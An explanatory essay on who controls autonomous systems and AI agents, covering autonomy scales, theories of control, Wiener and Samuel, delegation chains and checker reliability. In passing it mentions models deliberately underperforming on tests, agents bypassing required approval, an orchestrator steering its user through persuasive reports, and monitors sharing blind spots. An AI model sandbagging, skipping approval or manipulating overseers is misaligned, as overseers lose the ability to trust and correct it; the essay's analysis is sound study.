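# Who controls autonomous systems: machines that serve people, machines that run other machines, and who answers for them

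## What do control, autonomy and delegation mean when machines are involved?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task for some time without a person directing each step. Aircraft autopilots and power-plant controllers are old examples. The newest are AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools or machines to pursue a goal someone gave them. Several fields study the control of such systems, but they often mean different things by "control". Engineers have long studied how the systems hold a process steady. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, ask what a person watching the machine can still do about its behavior. Philosophers and lawyers ask who is responsible when something goes wrong.

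In its broadest sense, control is the power to bring something into the state one wants. It always applies to a particular variable, over a particular range and time. A driver controls a car's speed, within the limits of the engine and brakes and for as long as they work, but has no control over ice on the road.

### The feedback loop

The thermostat is the usual first example of a machine that controls something. Someone sets it to a target value, which engineers call the set point, of 20 degrees. The device measures the room's temperature, compares the reading with 20, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. Then it measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each reading affects the heater, which in turn affects the next reading. *Control Systems*, an overview from the electrical engineers' professional association IEEE, describes the same cycle of sensing, computing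 a correction and acting in devices from building thermostats to spacecraft guidance computers.

A boiler on a timer runs from six to eight every morning whether the house is freezing or already warm. The loop is open, so the boiler heats the room without controlling its temperature. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does control the temperature, but only within limits. In a severe enough cold spell, the heater runs at full power and the room stays at 16. The thermostat does not need to understand heat or comfort to control the temperature, and it did not choose the 20-degree setting.

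### Regulating, setting the goal, and having authority

In a rented office, the thermostat regulates the temperature, and the tenant who turns the dial decides what the temperature should be. The landlord can lock the dial, replace the device or cut the power to the boiler, and so has authority over the whole arrangement. Each of the three can correctly be said to control the temperature.

A person can have authority over a machine without being able to use it. A landlord who has lost the key to the boiler room still has authority over the boiler under the lease, but can't exercise it tonight. The landlord lacks an override, which is the power to stop or reverse what a system does even if the system doesn't respond to commands. Throwing the circuit breaker is an override, but turning down the dial is not, because it works only if the thermostat responds.

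A thermostat can only regulate temperature, so people are unlikely to confuse running the heating with deciding how warm people should be. That confusion is much easier with machines that make plans, and someone who is happy for software to run the heating may well object to it deciding how warm people should be.

### Supervisory control

Most industrial machinery falls between a hand-operated tool and a thermostat that a household sets and forgets. Engineers call this middle ground supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report from a 1983 workshop held by a committee of the US National Research Council, gives the standard account. In the strict definition, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop,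 regulating the process through its own sensors and motors.

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with offices. A supervisor gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the supervisor. How involved the supervisor has to be depends on how capable the staff are. Sheridan and Hennessy also noticed a weakness that comes with the analogy. Supervisors see and act only through the computer, so much of what they believe about the process comes from its reports, and they may not know whether it is adjusting to feedback from the world or simply carrying out a fixed sequence.

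The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps. In a power plant, for example, an operator plans a start-up, instructs the computer, monitors the gauges while continually adjusting set points, intervenes if something fails, and learns from the episode before planning the next start-up. The learning takes much longer than the adjustments. People and machines can split these jobs in surprising ways. In the nuclear plants of the early 1980s, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards in the most extreme conditions, while operators took the follow-up actions and managed the milder failures.

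Machines that direct other machines are not new. In the 1984 account, a computer that dealt with the human supervisor could sit above many low-level controllers, each closing its own loop, and the branching could repeat with more layers of computers in between. The workshop also concluded that such systems can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. That was a fair description of what computers could do in 1984, but it holds less well for current AI agents, which routinely break a request into subgoals of their own.

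### Autonomy as a matter of degree

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. In practice, there are many arrangements between manual and automatic, though this definition makes automation sound all-or-nothing. Thomas Sheridan, who chaired the Florida workshop, had already tried to rank these arrangements in 1978, when he and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles and manipulators.

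In the version that later writers usually reprint, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests a single course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then reports. By level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The step from 5 to 6 means that the computer will act even if the person never responds because they are distracted or asleep.

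A single ladder of automation levels can't show, though, that a system may automate some functions more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Software that collects and interprets every radar return but leaves the decision to an officer is heavily automated in the first two functions and barely automated in the third. They also noted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

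Outside engineering, people mostly use a coarser vocabulary, that of the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives definitions that many others have borrowed:

- With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and fire only when a person commands it.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can do both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it.
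- With a human out of the loop, it does both with no human input at all.

Sheridan's level 5 roughly corresponds to having a person "in the loop", and level 6 to having a person "on the loop". These phrases have spread well beyond weapons research. For example, US nuclear policy forbids agencies from using AI in a way that removes a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

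The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are probably too ambiguous to rely on for this. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should drop them. His best example is a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its own speed and distance from the car ahead. The person who steers and who switched the cruise control on is in the loop if the relevant process is driving, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance, even though nothing about the car has changed. The same ambiguity arises with the unmanned aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a piloted jet, whose pilot is supposed to call plays for them. An observer might describe that pilot as on the loop, but a former NATO secretary general has said that a human who only gives the initial order is out of it.

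DiNapoli adds that the loop terms set no threshold for how much the human has to contribute. Human Rights Watch partly conceded this in 2012, when it counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited enough. The terms therefore work as shorthand if the speaker specifies which process the loop runs through. But they don't establish whether the person has any real control over the outcome, so DiNapoli would replace them with a standard of "meaningful human control". In the wider literature, that term means control that keeps a system responsive to human reasons and its acts traceable to a responsible person.

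### A scale for AI agents

The most useful current scale for AI agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names each level of autonomy after the role left to the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. It illustrates the levels with an imagined agent that has the same model and tools at every level and receives the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

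| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user does the research | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | Edit the plan, take over the agent's work at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, asking for preferences and expertise | Pause it, comment, request changes |
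| 4 | Approver | Works alone, returning for a password or a sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report, working around every obstacle | Read the logs, press an emergency off-switch |

The last column matters most because it shows how much control the user keeps. Between levels 2 and 3, the user may lose the ability to take the work back and has to send the agent a message instead. By level 5, the user no longer regulates anything or adjusts any goal after the first request, and can only switch the agent off.

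The scale has caught on in work on AI risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts it and requires stricter governance at higher levels. Its labels can be confused with those of other scales, because some scales name the human's role and others the AI's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets it beside a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role. On the Morris scale, a "consultant" is a machine that a human calls on for help, while on this one it is a human whom the machine calls on.

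Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with dozens of tools that checks with its user before every step has low autonomy and high agency. This distinction seems right, and it means that a very powerful system can in principle be at level 1.

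Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it. The proposed test first runs an agent with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent's success rate passes a threshold, which determines its level. An incompetent agent that its developer built to work alone would fail the early rounds and be rated less autonomous than it is. The level also describes how the developer designed the agent to behave, and an agent required to seek approval might still act without it because of a fault or a workaround.

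### Principals, agents and orchestrators

The scale covers one user and one agent, but describing arrangements with more parties requires a few more terms. A principal is the person, organisation or system on whose behalf an agent acts. Delegation means handing a task to another person or machine together with some authority to decide how to do it. A user who asks a level 3 agent for a research report therefore delegates quite a lot, while a user who sets a thermostat delegates nothing, because the thermostat has no discretion. Delegation replaces the user's direct control, which people exercise through their own actions, with indirect control, which they exercise through whoever or whatever acts on their behalf.

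A principal need not be human. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot consults a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. This remains true if the medical agent asks the chatbot a clarifying question, because the chatbot made the first request. An AI agent that does this on a larger scale, assigning work to other agents or machines and collecting the results, is an orchestrator. It has the same position as the middle computer in the 1984 account of supervisory control, but with far more discretion.

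Responsibility for an outcome is harder to trace when those in the middle of a chain of delegation have discretion. For example, an orchestrator might pass a clean-up job to another agent, which then deletes a hospital's appointment records.

- Causal responsibility is a matter of what brought the outcome about, and here it may include both agents, the person who made the request and whoever gave the agents access to the records.
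- Moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses the term, depends on whether a person stands in the right relation to their actions for others to properly hold them accountable.
- Legal responsibility is a matter of whom the law requires to pay, repair the damage or face punishment, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing morally wrong.

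In everyday speech, "responsibility" can also mean a duty, as when the hospital has a responsibility to keep backups. These kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. In some cases, there may be a harm that someone should answer for even though no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

An orchestrator takes its goals from people and may have more direct power over other machines than any of those people do. Does it control the machines, or do the people control them through it? If it does control them, could it escape the control of the people it serves, even though none of them authorized it to change the arrangement or to prevent them from stopping it?

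## Can a machine built to serve people be said to control other machines?

The definition of control that best fits this question comes from *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. He proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Someone flying a model aircraft by radio controls it because they can make it climb, turn or land as they please. If the rudder jams, the pilot can no longer make it turn, and to that extent has lost control of it.

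The word "can" means the pilot keeps control even while leaving the sticks alone. The word "wants" separates a controller from a mere cause. A gust of wind may flip the aircraft, but it doesn't control the aircraft because it isn't trying to do anything. Dennett needed this distinction because people worry that the past controls them if it causes everything they do. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) still relies on it, using remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causing something differs from controlling it. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but can't steer it once it has left the barrel.

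A computer does only what its program and inputs make it do, so it is puzzling to say that it "can" do something else. In *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), John McCarthy criticized Dennett for not being concrete enough about the word, and offered an account that he and Patrick Hayes had published in 1969. In their account, several simple machines send one another signals. Machine 1 can put machine 3 into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals from machine 1 would do so, even if machine 1 will actually send different ones. An engineer could test this by disconnecting machine 1 and sending the signals by hand. In this sense, a thermostat that will leave the heater off all night can still turn it on.

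### Three machines

A thermostat can put a household heater into either of its normal states, on or off. If a thermostat can want anything, it therefore controls the heater. This is true even when the weather is too cold for the thermostat to control the room's temperature, because it could still switch the heater off.

A cooling controller in a large building can slow a pump, speed up a fan or raise the temperature of the chilled water, and many combinations of these will keep the building cool. People set the target temperature but leave settings such as pump speed to the controller. It controls each machine that responds to its signals. If a technician switches one pump to manual, the controller no longer controls that pump and has to make up the difference with the others.

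An orchestrator passes the test less clearly. It can start an agent on a search, redirect it halfway through or stop it, so it has a good deal of control over what the agent works on. It has less control over how well the agent does the work. A general-purpose agent's "normal range of states" is hard to define, but it presumably includes returning a correct answer, and the orchestrator can tell the agent to return one but can't ensure that it does. Human managers are in much the same position with their staff.

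### Does the controller have to want anything?

Dropping the word "wants" from the definition of control, as McCarthy's account of "can" does without it, would make the definition too broad. A box that sends random signals to a heater can, in McCarthy's sense, put the heater into either state, but few people would say that the box controls it.

*Physical limits of inference* (2007), a mathematical paper, also defines control without mentioning wants. It treats a device as a pair: a setup X, which is how the device starts out, and a conclusion Y, which is its answer to a yes-or-no question. Let Γ be the thing to be controlled, f a question about its state (such as "is the heater on?") and b one of the two answers. The device controls Γ if, for every f and every b, there is a setup x such that

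X = x ⇒ Y = f(Γ) = b.

In words, for every possible answer, some setting of the device both makes that answer true and makes the device give it. A remote switch with an accurate indicator light meets both conditions for a heater. Without the light, the switch can still force the heater on or off, but it has no conclusion that matches the result, which the paper calls semi-control. The definition captures something like knowing what one has done, but it doesn't explain why the device ends up with one setting rather than another, which Dennett uses "wants" to explain.

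If control instead required conscious desire, this would rule out thermostats, but also companies and governments, which people constantly describe as being in control of things. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) prefer a functional reading of desire, on which a corporation can want to maximise shareholder value although it feels nothing. They extend this to any AI system whose behavior is goal-directed enough. Dennett himself allowed for states that are merely like desires.

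However, a functional want should be more than a figure of speech. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes a test that philosophers apply to human action. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in other similar circumstances. The paper calls such a state a control variable and extends the idea to the goals of AI systems. If an engineer raises the cooling controller's stored target from 22 degrees to 24, the chillers ease off. If the target stays at 22, the plant returns to 22 after a heat wave or a pump failure, through different adjustments each time. The target explains the plant's behavior better than any list of valve positions would. The boiler timer fails this test because nothing in it represents a warm room.

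A functional goal seems to be enough for a machine to count as controlling something, though it wouldn't show that the machine deserves blame or has interests. Even a thermostat meets this standard, but that does little harm as long as one remembers how narrow its goals are.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, like tomorrow's sunrise. They call whatever sets the goal an entity and whatever it uses to reach the goal a system. A thermostat can't set goals, so on their account the tenant is the entity that controls the temperature and the thermostat is the system. But they allow one thing to be both, and count the more autonomous AI systems as possible entities. An orchestrator that breaks a request into subgoals would be both, because its user deploys it as a system and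 it sets goals for other agents.

### Wiener and Samuel

The worry that a machine with this much discretion might stop being a servant is older than AI agents. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* published in May 1960. Wiener (1960) began by attacking the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He thought those who held this view wrongly inferred that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

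Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine also periodically examines its past games and calculates which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their maker.

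Wiener then compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but, he wrote, "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome who came to dominate a less intelligent master. He thought machines came closer to dominating their owners in the same way as they became more capable.

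Wiener's other argument was about speed, and it applies even if the machine isn't clever. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to matter. He added that being able to stop the machine isn't enough. Patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles but fall over because they can't sense the position of their bodies. Likewise, if a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner can stop production whenever he likes but still goes bankrupt if he learns about the unsold bottles six months late. If people can't interfere in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

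Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, malfunctions aside, puts out nothing that people haven't put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or derived from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he argued, a person had to believe in magic or accept that the human will is an illusion too.

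Samuel was right that there is no magic in a learning machine. The program, its training and its inputs together determine what it does. But that doesn't mean the programmer chose each move, and a program that beats its author is making moves the author wouldn't have specified.

Samuel's claim about subsidiary intentions holds up least well today. In 1960, a person chose the factors that the checkers program weighed and wrote the rule for adjusting them. Today's AI developers choose the data and the training objective, but training then produces billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote. When an orchestrator splits a job into parts, it still derives its subgoals from the user's request, but no programmer specified the rules for deriving them. Whether machines have wills is disputed, and Samuel may be right that they don't. But if "wants" is read functionally, a machine doesn't need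 a will to control something.

Wiener also overstates his case. A programmer whose checkers program beats him can't predict its play, but he can still change the factors it weighs or turn it off. "Completely effective" control is a very high standard. The slave comparison is also only partly right. A useful assistant will make some choices that its employer didn't make and might not understand, so complete subservience is too much to ask. But a slave has interests of his own, which slavery overrides, while a capable machine need not have any. Some researchers have therefore tried to design systems that keep accepting correction however capable they become.

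The point about speed holds up best, although speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem in the bottle factory, where someone had six months to look in the warehouse. People lose control when the damage becomes irreversible before they learn of it, and this can happen with a slow machine that nobody checks. Wiener seems to have agreed. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger of computers getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who don't work out what machines can and can't do.

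Wiener's and Samuel's views had once been closer. In comments on a paper that Wiener wrote in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) quoted him as saying that the machine's dangers came from the human stupidity it embodied, not from any will of its own. Samuel thought this conclusion still held, though computers had become far more complex, and he regretted Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still worry, because a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal, faster than people can correct it, controls other machines just as effectively as one with a will.

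### Giving up control in order to gain it

Wiener and Samuel both wrote as if a person must lose any control that a machine gains. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci questions this in *The Control Paradox* (2020). He starts by observing that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then understandably fear that the technology is taking control away from them.

The distinction between direct and indirect control removes most of the paradox. A cook who opens a restaurant and hires kitchen staff no longer decides when to turn each steak. She gives up direct control of the stove and gains indirect control over dinner for eighty people, which she could never cook alone. Whether the exchange is good depends on whether the staff cook what she wants and whether she finds out when they don't.

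In the opening chapters of his book, Di Nucci also distinguishes controlling something from having control of it, and delegating control from ceding or losing it. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal illustrates the first distinction. While the lesson goes well, the instructor isn't controlling the car but has control over whether it stops. An instructor who falls asleep loses that control, although the pedal is still there. Di Nucci applies the same thinking to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives and may come to feel they have lost it. He suggests that a better understanding of delegation would help in both cases.

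A person has indirect control only if their choices affect the result. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as tsvibt (2022), makes this more precise with the idea of transmission. If X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z, then control passes through Y. A general controls privates this way by giving orders to a commander, who gives orders to the privates. A programmer who rewrites a function to change its behavior also controls what the function then does.

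Someone who makes a piece of code run faster has changed the code, but it still does the same things as before. That person has almost no control over what the code acts on, although people may find new uses for faster code. A person can therefore have a great deal of power over a machine and very little over what it does to others. For example, a technician who can replace any part of an orchestrator's hardware may have no influence on which agents it starts.

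### A room between 18 and 27 degrees

Control can be shared. Suppose the operators of a server room allow air temperatures between 18 and 27 degrees and tell a controller to use as little electricity as possible. At 18 degrees, the chillers draw 300 kilowatts and the servers' own fans draw 40, for a total of 340. At 27 degrees, the chillers draw only 150 kilowatts, but the fans work much harder and draw 160, for a total of 310. At 22 degrees, the chillers draw 220 kilowatts and the fans 60, for a total of 280, the lowest available. The controller picks 22 degrees and adjusts the chillers to hold that temperature.

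The operators can then change the limits. Assume that total power use rises steadily on either side of 22 degrees.

| What the operators allow | What the controller picks | Effect of the operators' change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 27 degrees | 22 | (starting point) |
| 18 to 30 degrees | 22 | None |
| 24 to 27 degrees | 24 | The room warms by two degrees |
| Exactly 20 degrees | 20 | The room cools by two degrees and the controller has no choice left |
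| Controller switched off | Nothing | The operators run the chillers themselves |

With the original limits, the machine controls the value, while people control the range and the switch. When the operators raise the lower limit to 24, they control the chillers through the controller, just as the general controls the privates through the commander. Raising only the upper limit doesn't affect the chillers, because that limit wasn't affecting the choice.

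However, Dennett's definition depends on what A *can* do, and the operators can make the room 24 degrees whenever they like, so they control the value too. Both claims can be true because they apply to different periods. The controller determines the temperature over the next five minutes, while the operators do so over an afternoon, if they check the readings and choose to change it. The operators' control also depends on the controller being unable to change its limits. If it could, it would control the range as well as the value.

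### Cooling plants and road junctions

Google has run a system of this kind. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and human operators decided whether to apply them. In August 2018, DeepMind announced that the software was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. A local control system checked the instructions before carrying them out, and operators could take over at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 percent.

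The software's purpose was the same in both years, but in 2016 its signals couldn't move a valve unless an operator agreed, so in McCarthy's sense it couldn't put the chillers into any state by itself. By 2018 it could, because engineers had connected its output to the machines. In 2022, engineers from DeepMind and Google reported trials of a related system at two commercial sites outside Google's own buildings, conducted with the building-systems company Trane, with energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent.

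Machines that serve different people are a harder case than pumps and chillers, which take commands only from their controller. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026), a preprint on AI systems that oversee other AI systems, cites the automated intersection manager of Au, Zhang and Stone (2010). A software "driver agent" in each car requests a reservation to pass through the junction, and the manager grants or refuses the request to keep traffic safe.

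The preprint treats this as one AI system controlling another, which is only partly right. The manager can make a car wait, but it can't make the car cross if its driver agent never requests passage, so it has only a veto over the crossing. Even the veto works only if the driver agent respects a refusal, because the manager grants passage but doesn't operate the brakes. If the cars comply, the manager controls which of them occupy the junction and when. The passenger, not the manager, chooses the destination. The car can serve its passenger while the manager serves everyone on the road, although a passenger in a hurry may disagree.

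According to the same preprint, finance has similar arrangements, in which supervisory AI looks for market abuse by trading algorithms. The two may serve parties with opposed interests, and it would be odd to say that the supervisory AI can't control the traders' machines merely because it serves a regulator.

### Can the same machine serve and control?

A machine can serve one party and control another. An orchestrator can serve its user and control the agents below it, as a sergeant takes orders from a captain and gives them to privates. *Physical limits of inference* proves that, in its strict sense of control, no device can control itself and no two distinguishable devices can control each other. These results don't rule out a chain of control with a machine in the middle.

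The person at the top also does not have to be better than the machine at everything. tsvibt describes a common form of control, such as giving orders or setting a thermostat, in which the controller sets the criterion that the delegate applies and is mostly superior to the delegate. The controller is not superior in every respect, because then there would be little point in delegating. This is a better model of a useful machine than Wiener's choice between complete subservience and complete intelligence. Its weakness is that a more ambitious delegate is harder to keep within bounds, since it has more to gain by escaping them.

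Serving and controlling conflict when a machine starts to control the people it serves in the same matter in which it is supposed to serve them. Wiener's Greek slave could do this without disobeying, by managing his master's opinions along with the household's affairs. An operator who knows the server room only through the controller's reports might, in principle, choose whatever limits those reports made look sensible. By Dennett's definition, the controller would control the operator's choice if it could get the operator to choose any limits it aimed at. This is far-fetched for a cooling controller, which has no goals about operators, but much less so for an orchestrator that writes its own progress reports in persuasive English and asks its user to approve the next step.

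People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues stress that AI can disrupt what people are trying to do without taking charge of anything. If an orchestrator's agents misread their instructions and undo one another's work, neither the user nor the orchestrator can get the result the user asked for.

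## What happens to control when machines delegate to machines?

When an orchestrator passes work to other agents, the person who made the request controls the result only indirectly, and how much control they have depends on what each party passes to the next. For example, the manager of a frozen-food warehouse expects a delivery of fish at six on Thursday morning. The fish needs a room at −25 degrees, but Room 2, which already holds ice cream, is at −18. The manager asks an orchestrator to get the room ready in time, keep the electricity bill low and keep the ice cream from softening. The orchestrator assigns the cooling to a refrigeration agent, which sends settings to the controller that runs the compressors.

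| Link | Task | Discretion | Permissions | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to orchestrator | Have room 2 ready by Thursday, cheaply, without softening the ice cream | How to divide the work and which agents to use | Settings for all six rooms, email, delivery calendar, £500 | Whether the room is ready, the cost, anything unusual |
| Orchestrator to refrigeration agent | Get room 2 to −25 by 6 a.m. on Thursday as cheaply as possible | When to run the compressors | Settings for room 2 until Thursday noon | Final temperature and cost |
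| Refrigeration agent to controller | Hold the temperature it receives | None | The compressors for room 2 | Sensor readings |

When machines delegate to other machines in a chain, each one gets a narrower task, less discretion and fewer permissions than the one above it, and the reports get shorter as they are passed back up. The last step is more like setting a thermostat than delegating.

The ice cream appears only in the first row. Electricity is cheapest at night, so the refrigeration agent switches the compressors off on Wednesday afternoon, lets the room warm to −8, and cools it hard after midnight. At six the room is at −25, the bill is low and every report is accurate. But the ice cream is ruined, even though no agent disobeyed an instruction it received.

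### The principal-agent problem

Economists call this kind of trouble the principal-agent problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes it as arising when a principal gives a task to an agent whose motives differ from the principal's. The agent may then put its own aims first or withhold information.

Part of the difficulty is hidden information. The refrigeration agent may have readings that show a leaking door seal, while the orchestrator has only the final temperature. Hidden action is another part, since the orchestrator can't tell from that temperature whether the room stayed cold all week. Instructions are also always incomplete, because nobody can list everything they would object to.

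Employers can narrow the gap with human staff by paying for results, but it is less clear what would narrow it with software. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that similar failures arise when designers specify an objective badly or a system exploits a loophole in it. They note that researchers have already found models that deliberately underperform on tests in controlled settings. They also expect the problem to change once agents routinely deal with agents that work for other people, whose objectives they don't know.

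How much can go wrong also depends on how much the principal leaves open. In a 1998 theory of delegation for software agents, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone distinguished closed delegation, in which the principal specifies the actions, from open delegation, in which the principal names a result and the delegate works out how to reach it. There are many degrees in between. The manager's and the orchestrator's requests were both very open, which is how the refrigeration agent came to choose a warm afternoon.

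They also graded delegation by what the delegate has agreed to. In strong delegation, the delegate knows about the task and accepts it. In mild delegation, the principal prompts the behavior without an agreement. In weak delegation, the principal relies on something the other party will do anyway. For example, someone walking to a bus stop may count on the people already there to flag down the bus. The weak form is easy to overlook in a chain of machines. The refrigeration agent's plan might depend on a night worker who usually shuts the door. That worker hasn't accepted any duty to report, so the agent may not find out in time that the door is open.

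### The DeepMind framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes how agents should hand over work, but doesn't test whether the proposal makes delegation safer. Under the proposal, a delegator should first estimate what the delegate can do at that moment, given its remaining budget, its current load and any other agents it relies on. The delegator should also assess the task itself, particularly how easily someone can verify the result and whether the task is reversible, as drafting an email is and sending one isn't.

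A delegate's own assurance that it can handle a task is weak evidence, because current models tend to be overconfident. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the aviation term "authority gradient" for a gap in experience or standing that hinders communication. A very capable orchestrator may assume that a weaker agent understands more than it does, and the weaker agent may carry out a bad request instead of challenging it.

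If a result would be too hard to check, the delegator should split the task until each part is small enough to verify, which the paper calls contract-first decomposition. This is a sensible rule, but it wouldn't have saved the ice cream, because the refrigeration agent's part was easy to verify and it passed. The paper recognises a version of this weakness in its discussion of misuse, where someone can break a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, but such pieces can also add up to harm by accident.

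The delegator then transfers authority, and should state the delegate's role, its limits and exactly how much autonomy it has, which can include permission to delegate further. More trusted agents would get more freedom, while less trusted ones might face spending caps and mandatory oversight. The danger in a long chain is what organisation theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of orders a subordinate carries out without question. If each agent complies with anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter, a small misunderstanding near the top passes all the way down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request that is technically safe but ambiguous in context, or to ask a person to confirm it. But people who constantly receive such questions start approving requests without reading them.

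Monitoring can cover either the outcome or the process. Hourly temperature readings would have revealed the warm afternoon, if whoever received them knew about the ice cream. Monitoring gets harder when agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, because A may have no agreement with C and no view of its work. Under the proposed solution, B checks C's work and cryptographically signs a summary of it. A then monitors how well B monitors C, perhaps by relying on a third party that has certified B's methods. The signature shows that B wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is correct.

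A delegator can verify a result by inspecting it directly, hiring an auditor, asking for a cryptographic proof or having several agents vote. The proof offers the strongest guarantee but also the narrowest, because it can show that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input, but not that it was the right program to run. Checking also takes time and money, so the framework lets agents skip most of these checks for short, low-stakes tasks.

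Accountability follows the contracts. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B liable even though the mistake was C's. B then seeks compensation from C. Because an ordinary user can't be expected to audit the tenth agent in a chain, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authorization.

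This part of the proposal would have delegates put down a financial stake, which they could lose if they fail, so it depends heavily on someone being able to pay. The stake would give a company a reason to supply reliable agents, but whether it would change an agent's behavior depends on how its developer trained it.

### How quickly an instruction degrades

Suppose each agent in a chain passes on an instruction correctly with probability 0.98, errors are independent, and no later agent repairs an earlier error. The probability that an instruction survives n agents is then 0.98ⁿ. A chain of ten agents would garble about 18% of its instructions, and a chain of twenty would garble about a third.

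The 0.98 is only an illustration, and the true figure surely varies with the task. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's published rules, but following those rules is different from passing on an instruction intact.

An orchestrator that instructs twenty agents directly has the same 0.67 chance of getting all twenty instructions across, but a mistake spoils only one agent's part of the work rather than everything below it, as it would in a chain.

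Checks help a great deal if they are independent. For example, a checker at every link could compare the outgoing instruction with the incoming one, and the sender could correct any errors it catches.

| Checker at each link | Errors that get through, per link | Survives 10 links | Survives 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Catches 90% of errors | 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Shares half the sender's blind spots, catches 90% of other errors | 1.1% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
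| Shares all the sender's blind spots | 2% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The last two rows are the worrying ones, because the obvious way to build a checker is to run another copy of the same model. A copy that misreads the same sentence in the same way will approve the error. Voting has the same weakness. If three agents are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right about 97 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90 percent of the time when they always make the same errors, which is no better than using one agent.

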